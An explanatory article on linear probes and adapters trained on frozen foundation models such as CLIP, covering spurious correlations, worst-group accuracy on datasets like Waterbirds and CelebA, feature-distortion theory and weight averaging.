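# Linear probes and adapters on frozen foundation models: robustness to spurious correlations and group shift

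## What are linear probes and adapters, and what does robustness mean here?

An image classifier that has learned to separate waterbirds from landbirds may label a gull a landbird because the gull is standing on land. In the photographs it learned from, nearly every waterbird had water behind it, so the background predicted the answer almost as reliably as the bird did. The bird is the *core feature*: it determines the label. The background is a *spurious feature*: it goes with the label in the training data and determines nothing. A classifier is robust to this spurious correlation if it stays accurate on the photographs where bird and background disagree. (The word "robustness" also covers resistance to inputs that an attacker has altered, which is a separate field.)

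Linear probes and adapters are two ways to build such a classifier with little compute on top of a *foundation model*, a large model pretrained on broad data and reused for many tasks. The model's *backbone* turns an input, such as a photograph, into an *embedding*, a vector of numbers. Inputs with similar content tend to get similar vectors. For a new task, one can either update every weight of the model on the task's data, which is *full fine-tuning*, or keep the backbone *frozen*, so that its weights never change, and train only a small added part, the *head*, on the embeddings. A *linear probe* is a head with a single linear classifier. An *adapter* is a small neural network. In most of the experiments on images it also sits on top of the embeddings, though some designs place adapters between the model's layers.

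The foundation model was trained on far broader data than the few thousand photographs of one task, so researchers have proposed small heads as a way to improve robustness as well as accuracy with little compute. But the head is still trained on the task's own data, which contains the shortcut.

### Three ways to classify with a frozen model

Most of the image experiments use CLIP, a model from OpenAI. In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) trained an image encoder and a text encoder together on 400 million images paired with text from the internet. Training pushed each image's embedding towards that of its own text and away from those of the other texts in the batch. Images and sentences therefore share one space, where cosine similarity (the cosine of the angle between two vectors) measures how well they match.

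*Zero-shot classification* uses this directly, with no training on the task. The user writes a sentence for each class, such as "This is a picture of a waterbird", and the text encoder turns it into a class embedding $v_c$. A photograph with embedding $u$ then gets the probabilities

$$p(c \mid u) = \frac{\exp(\hat v_c^\top \hat u / \tau)}{\sum_{k=1}^{C} \exp(\hat v_k^\top \hat u / \tau)}$$

where $C$ is the number of classes and the hats mean that each vector has been scaled to length 1, so that the product of two of them equals their cosine similarity. The function that turns scores into probabilities in this way is the softmax. The temperature $\tau$ sets how sharply it reacts. Suppose a photograph has similarity 0.25 to "waterbird" and 0.22 to "landbird". At $\tau = 0.01$, the usual setting for CLIP, the model gives "waterbird" about 95 percent; at $\tau = 1$ it would give barely more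 than half. The predicted class is the same either way.

A linear probe drops the sentences and learns the class weights from labelled examples. With embeddings of $D$ numbers, its scores are

$$z = W^\top u, \qquad W \in \mathbb{R}^{D \times C}$$

and training adjusts $W$ to minimize the cross-entropy loss, which is the average of $-\log p(y_n \mid u_n)$ over the $N$ training examples, where $y_n$ is the correct label and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Minimizing the average loss over the training examples goes by the name *empirical risk minimization* (ERM), and it is the ordinary way to train nearly everything in machine learning. Each example counts equally in the average, however unusual it is.

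As Radford and colleagues point out, the zero-shot classifier is a linear classifier whose weights come from the text encoder. Setting each column of $W$ to a class embedding $\hat v_c$ makes the probe reproduce every zero-shot prediction, since scaling $u$ does not change which class scores highest. So if a trained probe does worse than zero-shot classification on some kind of photograph, the cause is the weights it learned, not its linear form.

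The adapter keeps the class sentences and moves the photographs instead. Zhang and Ré (2022), in *Contrastive Adapters for Foundation Model Group Robustness*, compute

$$f(u) = W_2^\top \, \mathrm{ReLU}(W_1^\top u), \qquad W_1 \in \mathbb{R}^{D \times H}, \; W_2 \in \mathbb{R}^{H \times D}$$

The first matrix reduces the embedding to $H$ numbers, usually 128. ReLU sets the negative ones to zero, which makes the network nonlinear. The second matrix expands the result back to $D$ numbers. The adapted embedding $f(u)$ then replaces $u$ in the zero-shot formula, with the same frozen class embeddings. Training updates only $W_1$ and $W_2$, again with the cross-entropy loss.

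This design descends from Gao, Geng and colleagues (2021), in *CLIP-Adapter*, who wanted better accuracy from a handful of examples per class. Their version blends old and new,

$$u^* = \alpha f(u) + (1-\alpha)\,u$$

so that $\alpha = 0$ gives back the zero-shot classifier untouched. Zhang and Ré tried a connection of this general kind, found that it did not help, and left it out. The difference is easy to overlook, because both papers say "adapter". One design has a built-in way back to the pretrained embedding and the other has to learn whatever it wants to keep.

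### What freezing saves

A frozen backbone always gives the same embedding for the same photograph, so it only has to process each training photograph once. Waterbirds, the bird dataset behind the opening example, has 4,795 training photographs. A hundred passes of full fine-tuning would run photographs forwards and backwards through the whole network about 480,000 times. Training a head for a hundred passes takes 4,795 forward runs, plus a little computation on the stored embeddings. Zhang and Ré report about 30 minutes on one Nvidia P100 graphics card for a contrastive adapter, their own variant with an extra loss term. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) fitted a new final layer on 1.2 million images in minutes on a single card, once the embeddings were stored.

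The user also doesn't need the model's weights, because a probe or an adapter on top of the model needs only its embeddings. Companies often sell access to these embeddings through an API without releasing the model.

The number of trained weights is small too. For a CLIP model with 1,024-number embeddings, the two adapter matrices hold 2 × 1,024 × 128 = 262,144 weights, and Zhang and Ré count 263,424 in all. For the larger CLIP ViT-L/14, whose embeddings are shorter, they count 197,632. They report these totals as 1.03 and 0.77 percent of the 25.6 million weights in an ordinary ResNet-50, the image network that competing methods retrain. ViT-L/14 is many times larger than a ResNet-50, so the adapter is a much smaller share of that model. A linear probe for two classes on 1,024-number embeddings has only 2,048 weights, plus perhaps a constant per class.

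Comparing these methods with pretraining exaggerates how much compute they save. Radford and colleagues trained their largest ResNet model on 592 graphics cards for 18 days, but someone building a bird classifier would start from a pretrained model either way. The realistic alternative is full fine-tuning, which takes much less compute than pretraining and much more than training a head. Freezing the backbone also doesn't reduce the compute needed to use the classifier, since every new photograph still has to pass through the whole backbone.

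### Groups, worst-group accuracy and the robustness gap

To measure reliance on a shortcut, researchers divide the data into *groups*. A group is the set of examples that share a label and a further attribute, here the kind of bird and the kind of background. *Worst-group accuracy* is the accuracy on the group where the classifier does worst:

$$\mathrm{WGA}(f) = \min_{g} \; \Pr\big(f(x) = y \mid \text{group } g\big)$$

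The *robustness gap* is average accuracy minus worst-group accuracy. The following example uses an invented classifier and 1,000 photographs, with groups in roughly the same proportions as in the Waterbirds training data.

| Group | Photographs | Correct | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 730 | 723 | 99% |
| Landbirds on water | 40 | 34 | 85% |
| Waterbirds on land | 10 | 2 | 20% |
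| Waterbirds on water | 220 | 209 | 95% |
| All | 1,000 | 968 | 96.8% |

Average accuracy is 96.8 percent and worst-group accuracy is 20 percent, a gap of 76.8 percentage points. The average is high despite this failure because the worst group is only one percent of the data. A program that ignored the birds and answered from the background would get 950 of the 1,000 right.

Real networks behave similarly. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) fine-tuned a full ResNet-50 on Waterbirds with ERM. Its accuracy was 97.3 percent on average and 60.0 percent on the worst group.

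The average depends on how the groups are weighted. The Waterbirds test set contains equal numbers of each bird on land and on water, and on that mixture the invented classifier would score about 84 percent. Sagawa and colleagues therefore compute the average by weighting each group's accuracy by its share of the training data, and much later work follows them. Weighting by the test mixture instead gives a smaller robustness gap for the same classifier. The gap is also hard to interpret without the worst-group accuracy, since a classifier that is equally bad on every group has a gap of zero.

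### Group shift and dataset shift

Worst-group accuracy also gives a lower bound on test accuracy when only the group proportions change. Suppose the test data consist of the same groups as the training data in different proportions, so that $P_{\text{test}} = \sum_g \beta_g P_g$, where $P_g$ is the distribution of examples in group $g$ and the shares $\beta_g$ add up to 1. Test accuracy is then the average of the group accuracies weighted by $\beta_g$, so it cannot fall below worst-group accuracy, whatever the proportions. This guarantee holds only if the distribution of examples within each group stays the same.

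*Group shift* covers such changes in how common the groups are, and differences between groups within a class. Zhang and Ré test three sources of group shift, in which the groups within a class differ in a spurious feature, are different subclasses (gibbons and gorillas within "ape"), or come from different data collections. In *Change is Hard*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) distinguish spurious correlations from rare attributes, rare classes, and attributes that never appear in training. They find that existing methods help with some of these but not others.

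In *dataset shift*, by contrast, the test set comes from a different source than the training set, such as sketches instead of photographs. *WILDS* (2020), a benchmark of ten datasets with realistic shifts, makes a similar distinction between tests on domains absent from training and tests on familiar domains in new proportions. A model can do well on sketches of birds and still fail on waterbirds in a forest. High average accuracy on a new dataset doesn't rule out this failure, because the dataset may contain very few such birds.

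### Two kinds of frozen backbone

The word "frozen" is also used for two different kinds of backbone, and papers often cite results about one to support claims about the other. An *off-the-shelf backbone* is frozen as pretrained, without any training on the task's data. A *fine-tuned-then-frozen backbone* is first fully fine-tuned on the task's biased training set. Researchers then freeze it and fit a new final layer on held-out data, a step called *last-layer retraining*.

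Kirichenko and colleagues ran the same last-layer retraining on an off-the-shelf backbone and a fine-tuned one, both starting from a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet, the standard collection of labelled photographs. On Waterbirds, the off-the-shelf backbone reached a worst-group accuracy of 88.7 percent and the fine-tuned one 92.9 percent. On CelebA, a dataset of celebrity faces, the figures were 73.1 and 88.3 percent, a gap of 15 points. A good result for last-layer retraining after fine-tuning therefore does not carry over to a probe on a model that hasn't been fine-tuned. Fine-tuning first also removes the practical advantages of probing a frozen model, because it requires access to the weights and at least one full training run.

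### The datasets

Six datasets appear often in this literature. For each one, the table gives the sizes of the smallest training group and the largest group with the same label.

| Dataset | Task | What separates the groups | Smallest group | Largest group of the same class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | waterbird or landbird | background | 56 | 1,057 |
| CelebA | blond or not | gender | 1,387 | 22,880 |
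| Living-17 | 17 kinds of animal | subclass | 1,009 | 1,076 |
| CIFAR-10.02 | 10 kinds of object | source collection | 431 | 4,039 |
| MultiNLI | relation between two sentences | negation words | 1,521 | 67,376 |
| CivilComments | toxic comment or not | mention of an identity | 12,731 | 17,784 |

**Waterbirds** is an artificial dataset that Sagawa and colleagues made by cutting birds out of one photograph collection and pasting them onto backgrounds from another. The water backgrounds show ocean or lake, and the land backgrounds show bamboo or broadleaf forest. They put 95 percent of waterbirds on water and 95 percent of landbirds on land. The training set has 3,498 landbirds on land, 184 landbirds on water, 56 waterbirds on land and 1,057 waterbirds on water. Kirichenko and colleagues give the same four counts but with landbirds and waterbirds swapped.

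The labels also contain mistakes. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) reports that three species labeled as waterbirds in the dataset are landbirds. When the paper changes the mix of species within the smallest groups, most existing methods lose worst-group accuracy, so the guarantee described above can fail in practice. Most published results still use the uncorrected labels to stay comparable with earlier work.

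**CelebA** has 162,770 training photographs. Among people who are not blond, women and men are about equally common (71,629 and 66,874). Among blond people, there are 16 women for every man, and blond men are usually the group with the lowest accuracy. The test set contains only 180 blond men, so one photograph can change worst-group accuracy by more than half a percentage point.

The next two datasets contain no obvious shortcut. **Living-17** comes from *BREEDS* (2020), which merges ImageNet's fine-grained categories into broad classes and uses different subclasses for training and testing. Zhang and Ré changed the task by adding 5 percent of the images from each unseen subclass to the training data. They describe the result as balanced, with groups of 1,009 to 1,076 images. But 5 percent of an ImageNet category is about 65 images, so those sizes presumably describe the original training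 subclasses, which would make the full training set unbalanced.

**CIFAR-10.02** combines CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures of things such as airplanes and frogs, with CIFAR-10.2, a later imitation. *Accuracy on the Line* (2021) explains that CIFAR-10.2 was drawn from the same source of images and closely followed the original procedure. The two groups differ very subtly, in how human annotators filtered the pictures.

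In **MultiNLI**, one of the two text datasets, the task is to classify whether the second of two sentences follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. The crowd workers who wrote the contradictions often used "no", "never", "nobody" or "nothing". As a result, 76 percent of the training pairs with such a word are contradictions, compared with a third of all pairs. The hard cases are pairs that contain one of these words but whose second sentence still follows from the first. For example, if the postal service cost 36 dollars, then it cost citizens "almost nothing".

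The shortcut is weaker in **CivilComments**. In the training set, 16 percent of comments that mention an identity (such as female, Muslim or black) are toxic, compared with 8 percent of the others, based on counts in *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations* (LaBonte, Muthukumar and Kumar, 2023). Yang and colleagues classify MultiNLI as a case of a rare attribute and CivilComments as a rare attribute combined with a rare class; they classify neither text dataset as a case of spurious correlation.

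CivilComments also exists in two versions. LaBonte and colleagues merge eight identity categories into a single attribute, which gives the four groups used in the table. Kirichenko and colleagues follow the *WILDS* protocol and report accuracy on the worst of 16 overlapping groups, one for each pairing of a label with an identity. LaBonte and colleagues report 81.8 percent for last-layer retraining on group-balanced data, while Kirichenko and colleagues report 70.1 percent for nearly the same method. The different group definitions probably explain much of that difference.

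## Why did freezing the model come to be seen as good for robustness?

The case for freezing comes mainly from experiments on dataset shift, not from Waterbirds and the other group datasets. Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, compared full fine-tuning with linear probing on ten shifts. Full fine-tuning was more accurate on new examples from the same source as the training data (*in-distribution*), averaging 85.1 percent against 82.9 for the probe. It was less accurate on test sets from a different source (*out-of-distribution*), averaging 59.3 percent against 66.2. This was surprising because earlier comparisons had nearly all favored full fine-tuning, and researchers used probes mostly to inspect what a model had learned.

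### Ten dataset shifts

Kumar and colleagues chose backbones whose pretraining suited each task. For ImageNet they used CLIP's ViT-B/16 image encoder, and for DomainNet, a collection of sketches, paintings and photographs, a CLIP ResNet-50. For the remaining tasks they used ResNet-50s pretrained on unlabeled images with a method called MoCo. The one for satellite images was pretrained on satellite images.

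They tried six learning rates for full fine-tuning and a range of regularization strengths for the probe, ran each setting three times, and kept whatever did best on held-out in-distribution data. On ImageNet, where runs take a lot of compute, they tried three learning rates once each. They did not use the shifted test sets to make these choices, which is realistic because a user rarely knows in advance how the data will change.

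| Training data | Test data | Full fine-tuning | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| DomainNet sketches | photographs, clip art, paintings | 55.5 | 79.7 |
| ImageNet | ImageNet-R (paintings, sculptures and so on) | 52.4 | 70.6 |
| ImageNet | ImageNet-A (photographs that fooled a ResNet-50) | 27.8 | 45.7 |
| ImageNet | ImageNet-Sketch | 40.5 | 46.4 |
| FMoW, satellite images of North America | Africa and Europe | 32.0 | 36.6 |
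| Living-17 | unseen subclasses | 77.8 | 82.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | STL, another collection of small photographs | 82.4 | 85.1 |
| Entity-30 | unseen subclasses | 60.7 | 63.2 |
| ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | 71.5 | 69.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.1 | 92.3 | 82.7 |
| Average | | 59.3 | 66.2 |

The linear probe did worse than full fine-tuning on ImageNetV2 and CIFAR-10.1. Both test sets were built by repeating the original collection procedure as closely as possible, so there is very little shift, and an in-distribution advantage mostly carries over. Full fine-tuning was ahead in-distribution by 2.0 points on ImageNet and 5.5 on CIFAR-10.

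The average lead of seven points also depends heavily on a few rows. DomainNet, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A account for 60 of the 69 points in the probe's total lead across the ten shifts. On the other seven, the probe leads by an average of 1.2 points. The largest gap is on DomainNet, where the probe was also more accurate in-distribution (89.4 percent against 84.5), possibly because the training set has only about 20,000 images. That gap therefore does not show a trade-off between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy.

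To test whether fine-tuning had run for too long, Kumar and colleagues chose the settings for both methods, and the stopping point for fine-tuning, by accuracy on the shifted data itself. Full fine-tuning rose to 61.3 percent and the probe to 67.1, so most of the gap remained. The ranking reversed only on the satellite images, where full fine-tuning reached 40.2 percent and the probe 37.1.

They also tested training a linear probe first, then using it as the starting head for full fine-tuning, which no longer keeps the backbone frozen. This method, usually called LP-FT, averaged 85.7 percent accuracy in-distribution and 68.9 percent out-of-distribution, beating either method alone on both. It takes about as much compute as ordinary fine-tuning, because training the probe takes little.

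### How fine-tuning distorts features

Kumar and colleagues explain the result with a model simple enough to solve. The backbone is a matrix $B$ that turns an input $x$ into the embedding $Bx$, and the head is a vector $v$, so the prediction is $v^\top B x$. For one training example with correct output $y$ and squared error, the gradient for the backbone is

$$\nabla_B \,(v^\top B x - y)^2 = 2\,(v^\top B x - y)\, v\, x^\top$$

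The factor $x^\top$ at the end determines which features change. If a direction $q$ is perpendicular to every training input, then $x^\top q = 0$ for all of them, and no training step changes $Bq$. Fine-tuning therefore changes the features along directions present in the training data and leaves the others unchanged. Kumar and colleagues call this *feature distortion*. It does harm because the same head is applied to both the changed and the unchanged features.

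A two-dimensional example shows this. The correct output is $x_1 + x_2$, so the true weights are $(1, 1)$. The backbone computes a single number $b^\top x$ and the head multiplies it by $v$, so the model's weights are $v\,b$. Pretraining has found exactly the right direction, $b = (1,1)/\sqrt{2} \approx (0.71, 0.71)$. All training inputs lie on the first axis, where $x_2 = 0$, and the head starts at zero.

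The linear probe can change only $v$. Fitting the training data requires $v\,b_1 = 1$, so $v = \sqrt{2}$ and the weights are exactly $(1, 1)$. The second weight is correct even though the training data doesn't cover that axis, because the pretrained direction fixes the ratio between the two weights.

Full fine-tuning changes $v$ and $b_1$ together, while $b_2$ stays at 0.71 because its gradient is zero. With very small training steps and a training input at $x_1 = 1$, the two quantities change at the rates

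$$\frac{dv}{dt} = -2\,(v b_1 - 1)\, b_1, \qquad \frac{db_1}{dt} = -2\,(v b_1 - 1)\, v$$

Multiplying the first equation by $v$ and the second by $b_1$ gives the same right-hand side, so $b_1^2 - v^2$ never changes. At the start it equals $\tfrac12 - 0 = \tfrac12$. Training stops when the error is gone, at $v\,b_1 = 1$. Combining the two conditions gives

$$v^2\left(v^2 + \tfrac12\right) = 1 \quad\Rightarrow\quad v \approx 0.88, \quad b_1 \approx 1.13$$

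The weight on the first axis is $0.88 \times 1.13 \approx 1$, which is correct, but the weight on the second is only $0.88 \times 0.71 \approx 0.62$. Because the backbone also changed to fit the first axis, the head stopped growing before the second weight reached 1. For the input $(0, 1)$, the correct answer is 1, and the probe outputs 1 while the fine-tuned model outputs 0.62. Stopping training earlier would make this error larger, because the second weight rises steadily from zero along with $v$.

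The example also shows why LP-FT should help. If fine-tuning starts from the probe's head, $v = \sqrt{2}$, the training error is already zero, so the weights don't change. Kumar and colleagues prove this only for perfect pretrained features, where the probe alone would do just as well.

There is good evidence of distortion in real networks, though the effect is less clear than in two dimensions. On Living-17, full fine-tuning moved the embeddings of in-distribution images by 0.0188 on average and those of out-of-distribution images by 0.0167. The theory predicts that in-distribution embeddings move more, but the difference here is small, and it was reversed on the satellite images. LP-FT moved both sets of embeddings far less, by 0.0011 and 0.0009.

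Later work tested the mechanism more directly by keeping embeddings close to their original values during fine-tuning. *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (Morelli, Uselis and colleagues, 2026) compared embeddings before and after fine-tuning on ImageNet, using a similarity score that equals 1 when their geometry is the same. The score fell to 0.40 with ordinary fine-tuning but stayed at 1.00 with a penalty on how far each embedding moved. On CLIP's ViT-B/16, the penalized model averaged 64.5 percent accuracy on four shifted versions of ImageNet, compared with 59.1 percent for ordinary fine-tuning, and was slightly more accurate on ImageNet itself.

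LP-FT has a more mixed record. *Understanding Linear Probing then Fine-tuning Language Models from NTK Perspective* (2024) reports that LP-FT is more accurate out of distribution than full fine-tuning and changes the features less. *A Closer Look at Personalized Fine-Tuning in Heterogeneous Federated Learning* (2025) reports an advantage when many users adapt a shared model to their own data. But LP-FT compares less well with the frozen probe. In *Lipsum-FT* (2024), the probe matched or beat LP-FT on shifted versions of ImageNet with all three CLIP backbones, by 0.1, 1.1 and 2.9 points. The probe also did better in Kumar and colleagues' own results with CLIP on Living-17, scoring 87.6 percent to LP-FT's 86.1 on the larger backbone. *Two-Timescale Fine-tuning Provably Learns New Features for Two-Layer ReLU Networks* (2026) argues that LP-FT only delays the distortion, and finds about as much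 of it after LP-FT as after full fine-tuning.

### What the theorem assumes

The general theorem extends the two-dimensional case to many inputs and features. Let $L_{\text{ood}}$ be the mean squared error on the shifted data. As the pretrained features approach the right ones,

$$\frac{L_{\text{ood}}(\text{linear probe})}{L_{\text{ood}}(\text{full fine-tuning at time } t)} \to 0 \quad \text{for every } t$$

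With good enough features, the probe outperforms fine-tuning on shifted data by an arbitrarily large margin, no matter when fine-tuning stops. The theorem requires the shifted data to extend in directions that the training data lack, so it does not apply to near-copies such as CIFAR-10.1.

The probe's advantage also depends on good pretrained features. Suppose pretraining in the example above had found the direction $(1, 2)/\sqrt{5}$ instead. To fit the training data, the probe would need $v = \sqrt{5}$, and its weight on the second axis would be 2, twice the correct value. By the same calculation as before, fine-tuning would give a weight of about 0.85, much closer to the correct value. A probe extends whatever pretraining found, including any mistakes, to directions unseen in training. Kumar and colleagues saw this reversal in practice when they replaced the Living-17 backbone with an earlier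 MoCo model that was ten points worse on ImageNet. Full fine-tuning then reached 71 percent out-of-distribution, and the probe reached 66 percent.

The most important assumption for this subject is that no spurious feature leads the head to wrong predictions. In the theorem, the correct output is the same exact linear function of the input in training and at test, and the training data vary enough that, with perfect features, only the correct head fits them. In Waterbirds, by contrast, the training photographs include many forests and lakes, so the background is not an unseen direction, and a head that relies on it classifies 95 percent of them correctly. Freezing the model keeps its features intact but does not stop the head from relying on the background.

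The theorem therefore implies nothing about worst-group accuracy, and good features do not guarantee that it will be high. According to *Stranger Things* (2026), a linear probe on Meta's recent DINOv3 backbone is 23.9 points less accurate when objects appear in atypical scenes than in typical ones.

### A probe can lose robustness too

CLIP also allows zero-shot classification, without a probe or fine-tuning, and a probe looks less robust than the zero-shot classifier. Radford and colleagues trained a linear probe on ImageNet with their best CLIP model. The probe raised ImageNet accuracy by 9.2 points over zero-shot, to 85.4 percent, but average accuracy on seven shifted datasets fell slightly. It gained on ImageNetV2 and lost 4.7 points on ImageNet-R, 3.8 on ObjectNet (everyday objects in varied scenes), 2.8 on ImageNet-Sketch and 1.9 on ImageNet-A.

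The backbone never changed, so the loss of robustness must come from the weights that the probe learned on ImageNet, not from feature distortion. A probe trained on 16 labeled images per class matched zero-shot classification on ImageNet but was less robust to the shifts. As the training data grew, the probe's robustness advantage over conventional ImageNet models shrank until it had mostly disappeared.

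Radford and colleagues asked whether the probe's gain on ImageNet came mainly from spurious correlations, and said they had no confident answer. That explanation would fit, because a zero-shot classifier has never seen the task's training set and cannot learn its shortcuts. They caution, though, that it can still use shortcuts learned in pretraining. Fang, Ilharco and colleagues tested five possible sources of CLIP's robustness in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* and found that the main one was the diversity of its training data. The text encoder's class weights reflect that diversity, whereas a probe's weights come from ImageNet alone.

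### Averaging the old and new weights

If the zero-shot classifier is more robust and the trained one more accurate on the task, one can try to mix them. Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021), in *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*, did so by averaging the weights themselves. With zero-shot weights $\theta_0$ and trained weights $\theta_1$, their method, WiSE-FT, uses

$$\theta = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_0 + \alpha\,\theta_1$$

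They recommend $\alpha = 0.5$ when nothing is known about the shift. The result is a single network, so it costs no more to run than either original. For CLIP's ViT-L/14, they report:

| Classifier | ImageNet | Average of five shifts |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 76.6 | 73.4 |
| Linear probe | 85.2 | 72.6 |
| Full fine-tuning | 86.2 | 68.6 |
| Average of zero-shot and probe | 83.7 | 75.9 |
| Average of zero-shot and full fine-tuning | 86.8 | 76.9 |

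The first three rows agree with both earlier findings: the probe beats full fine-tuning under shift, and zero-shot classification beats the probe. Averaging improves on all three. Averaging only the two heads keeps the backbone frozen, and it scores 1.5 points lower than the probe on ImageNet but 3.3 points higher under shift.

Averaging the weights of two heads on a frozen backbone is the same as averaging their scores, which makes the gain fairly easy to understand. When the heads disagree, the average usually follows the one whose top class has the larger lead. Wortsman and colleagues found that the probe tends to have the larger lead on ImageNet and the zero-shot classifier on shifted data, so the average tends to follow whichever is more accurate. The gain from averaging whole networks is harder to explain, since averaging two networks trained separately from scratch usually gives a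 network no better than chance. Averaging works here because accuracy stays high all along the straight line between the pretrained weights and the fine-tuned ones, though Wortsman and colleagues leave open exactly why it does.

They also found that full fine-tuning is very sensitive to its settings. Learning rates of $3 \times 10^{-5}$ and $3 \times 10^{-6}$ gave ImageNet accuracies only 0.3 points apart, but accuracy under shift differed by as much as 8 points. Kumar and colleagues chose settings using in-distribution validation data, which can't reliably detect such a difference.

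This affects how much weight to give the table of ten shifts. Kumar and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP's ViT-B/16 to 81.7 percent on ImageNet and got 52.4 percent on ImageNet-R. *The Geometry of Robustness* (2026) lists 81.3 percent on ImageNet and 65.6 percent on ImageNet-R for the same backbone after fine-tuning, and Morelli and colleagues list 81.3 and 71.3 percent. The model that Morelli and colleagues list averages 59.1 percent on the four ImageNet shifts, compared with 58.1 percent for Kumar and colleagues' probe and 48.1 percent for their fine-tuned model.

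A likely reason for the difference is the starting head. Kumar and colleagues started full fine-tuning from a random head, while Wortsman and colleagues, like much of the work that follows them, started from the zero-shot classifier. The distortion theory favors the second choice, because the backbone has to change less when the head is already good. On this backbone, much of the probe's advantage may therefore have come from comparing it with a poorly initialized fine-tuned model. But on the larger ViT-L/14, Wortsman and colleagues' probe was still four points ahead, even though they started fine-tuning from the zero-shot head.

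### Does the ordering hold on newer backbones?

In newer experiments, zero-shot classification is still mostly more robust to distribution shift than full fine-tuning. Morelli and colleagues repeated the ImageNet experiment with SigLIP2, a 2025 model from Google that also pairs images with text. Full fine-tuning raised ImageNet accuracy from 78.5 to 82.8 percent but lowered average accuracy on four shifts from 71.8 to 60.5 percent. WiSE-FT reached 84.8 percent on ImageNet and 72.8 percent on the shifts. Yuan, Meng and colleagues (2025), in *Feed Two Birds with One Scone*, found the same trade-off on four CLIP backbones. The size of the loss varies a lot, and in the ViT-B/16 results that Morelli and colleagues list, full fine-tuning lowers accuracy under shift by only 0.4 points.

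Neither re-test includes a linear probe, so they are better evidence that large changes to the backbone are risky than that a probe is the best alternative. *DINOv3 Beats Specialized Detectors* (2026) also supports the first claim, on a task far from ImageNet, the detection of manipulated images. Restricting changes to the backbone gave better results on new datasets than full fine-tuning, and the gap was much wider when training data were scarce. Probes have improved with their backbones. *DINOv3* (2025) reports that linear probes on its features score 10 points higher on ImageNet-R and 13 points higher on ObjectNet than probes on DINOv2 features.

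Full fine-tuning does better than freezing under shift when the pretrained model performs poorly on the task to begin with. Morelli and colleagues tested CLIP on iWildCam, a dataset of animal photographs from automatic cameras. Under shift, full fine-tuning raised its macro F1 score, which gives rare and common species equal weight, from 11.0 (zero-shot) to 35.6. On satellite images, fine-tuning raised accuracy in the worst region from 18.7 to 40.2 percent. Yuan and colleagues also found that full fine-tuning improved performance on iWildCam, both in-distribution and under shift.

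On satellite images, the frozen features also fall short, so poor class sentences alone may not explain the weak zero-shot accuracy. *Who Needs Labels?* (2026) trained heads on frozen SigLIP2 embeddings and reached a worst-group accuracy of 30.0 percent. Adapting the backbone to satellite images before training the heads raised this to 36.8 percent.

*Layer by layer, module by module* (2026) finds that when the task's images differ strongly from the pretraining data, probes on the final layer of a vision transformer deteriorate, while probes on intermediate layers hold up better. Whether a probe or full fine-tuning works better also varies between models of the same kind. In *EEG Foundation Models Need Channel Adaptation, but Fixed Channel Mappings Often Suffice* (2026), a study of models for brain recordings, full fine-tuning did worse than a frozen probe in 19 of 24 conditions for one model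 and better in 19 of 25 for another. The study did not test dataset shift.

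## Do ordinary probes and adapters help the worst-served group?

A head trained on frozen embeddings nearly always raises average accuracy on its own task. Its effect on the worst-served group is much less predictable, and it can raise or lower that group's accuracy by more than fifty points.

### The 2022 baselines

The broadest early evidence comes from Zhang and Ré. They began by measuring the zero-shot classification accuracy of 11 foundation models: seven versions of CLIP, two of CLOOB, a related image-and-text model, and two GPT-Neo language models. The nine benchmarks covered birds, faces, objects, satellite images, online comments and product reviews. Worst-group accuracy was clearly lower than average accuracy on all of them except the satellite images and the product reviews.

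They then trained linear probes and adapters with ERM, without group labels. However, they used group labels in the validation data to choose the class sentences, training settings and stopping point that gave the best worst-group accuracy. Their probes and adapters therefore had more help than ordinary training usually gets. The table gives worst-group accuracy in percent, with average accuracy in brackets.

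| Dataset | CLIP backbone | Zero-shot | Linear probe | Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | ResNet-50 | 36.6 (92.2) | 7.9 (93.5) | 60.8 (96.0) |
| Waterbirds | ViT-L/14 | 25.7 (87.3) | 65.9 (97.6) | 78.4 (97.8) |
| CelebA | ResNet-50 | 74.0 (81.9) | 11.9 (94.7) | 36.1 (94.2) |
| CelebA | ViT-L/14 | 62.1 (71.9) | 28.3 (94.7) | 36.7 (94.2) |
| Living-17 | ResNet-50 | 6.0 (86.7) | 53.3 (90.8) | 70.7 (94.0) |
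| Living-17 | ViT-L/14 | 4.0 (86.6) | 84.0 (98.6) | 82.8 (98.2) |
| CIFAR-10.02 | ResNet-50 | 39.1 (69.9) | 51.3 (77.7) | 68.8 (86.0) |
| CIFAR-10.02 | ViT-L/14 | 72.0 (93.2) | 87.5 (96.1) | 87.0 (96.9) |

Training raised average accuracy in all 16 comparisons with zero-shot classification. Worst-group accuracy rose in 11 of them and fell in five.

Four of the five losses are on CelebA, where every trained head lowered worst-group accuracy by 25 to 62 points while raising average accuracy by 12 to 23. Blond men are 0.85 percent of the training data, so a 62-point loss on them lowers the average by only about half a point. The average gain is also less impressive than it looks, because a classifier that called nobody blond would be right about 85 percent of the time, which beats both zero-shot classifiers. A head can gain a lot by learning only that blond hair is rare, and it is especially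 rare among men (2 percent, against 24 percent of women).

The fifth loss is on Waterbirds, where the ResNet-50 probe lowered worst-group accuracy from 36.6 to 7.9 percent. The same procedure on the same photographs raised it from 25.7 to 65.9 percent with ViT-L/14, so the backbone alone can determine whether a probe helps or hurts.

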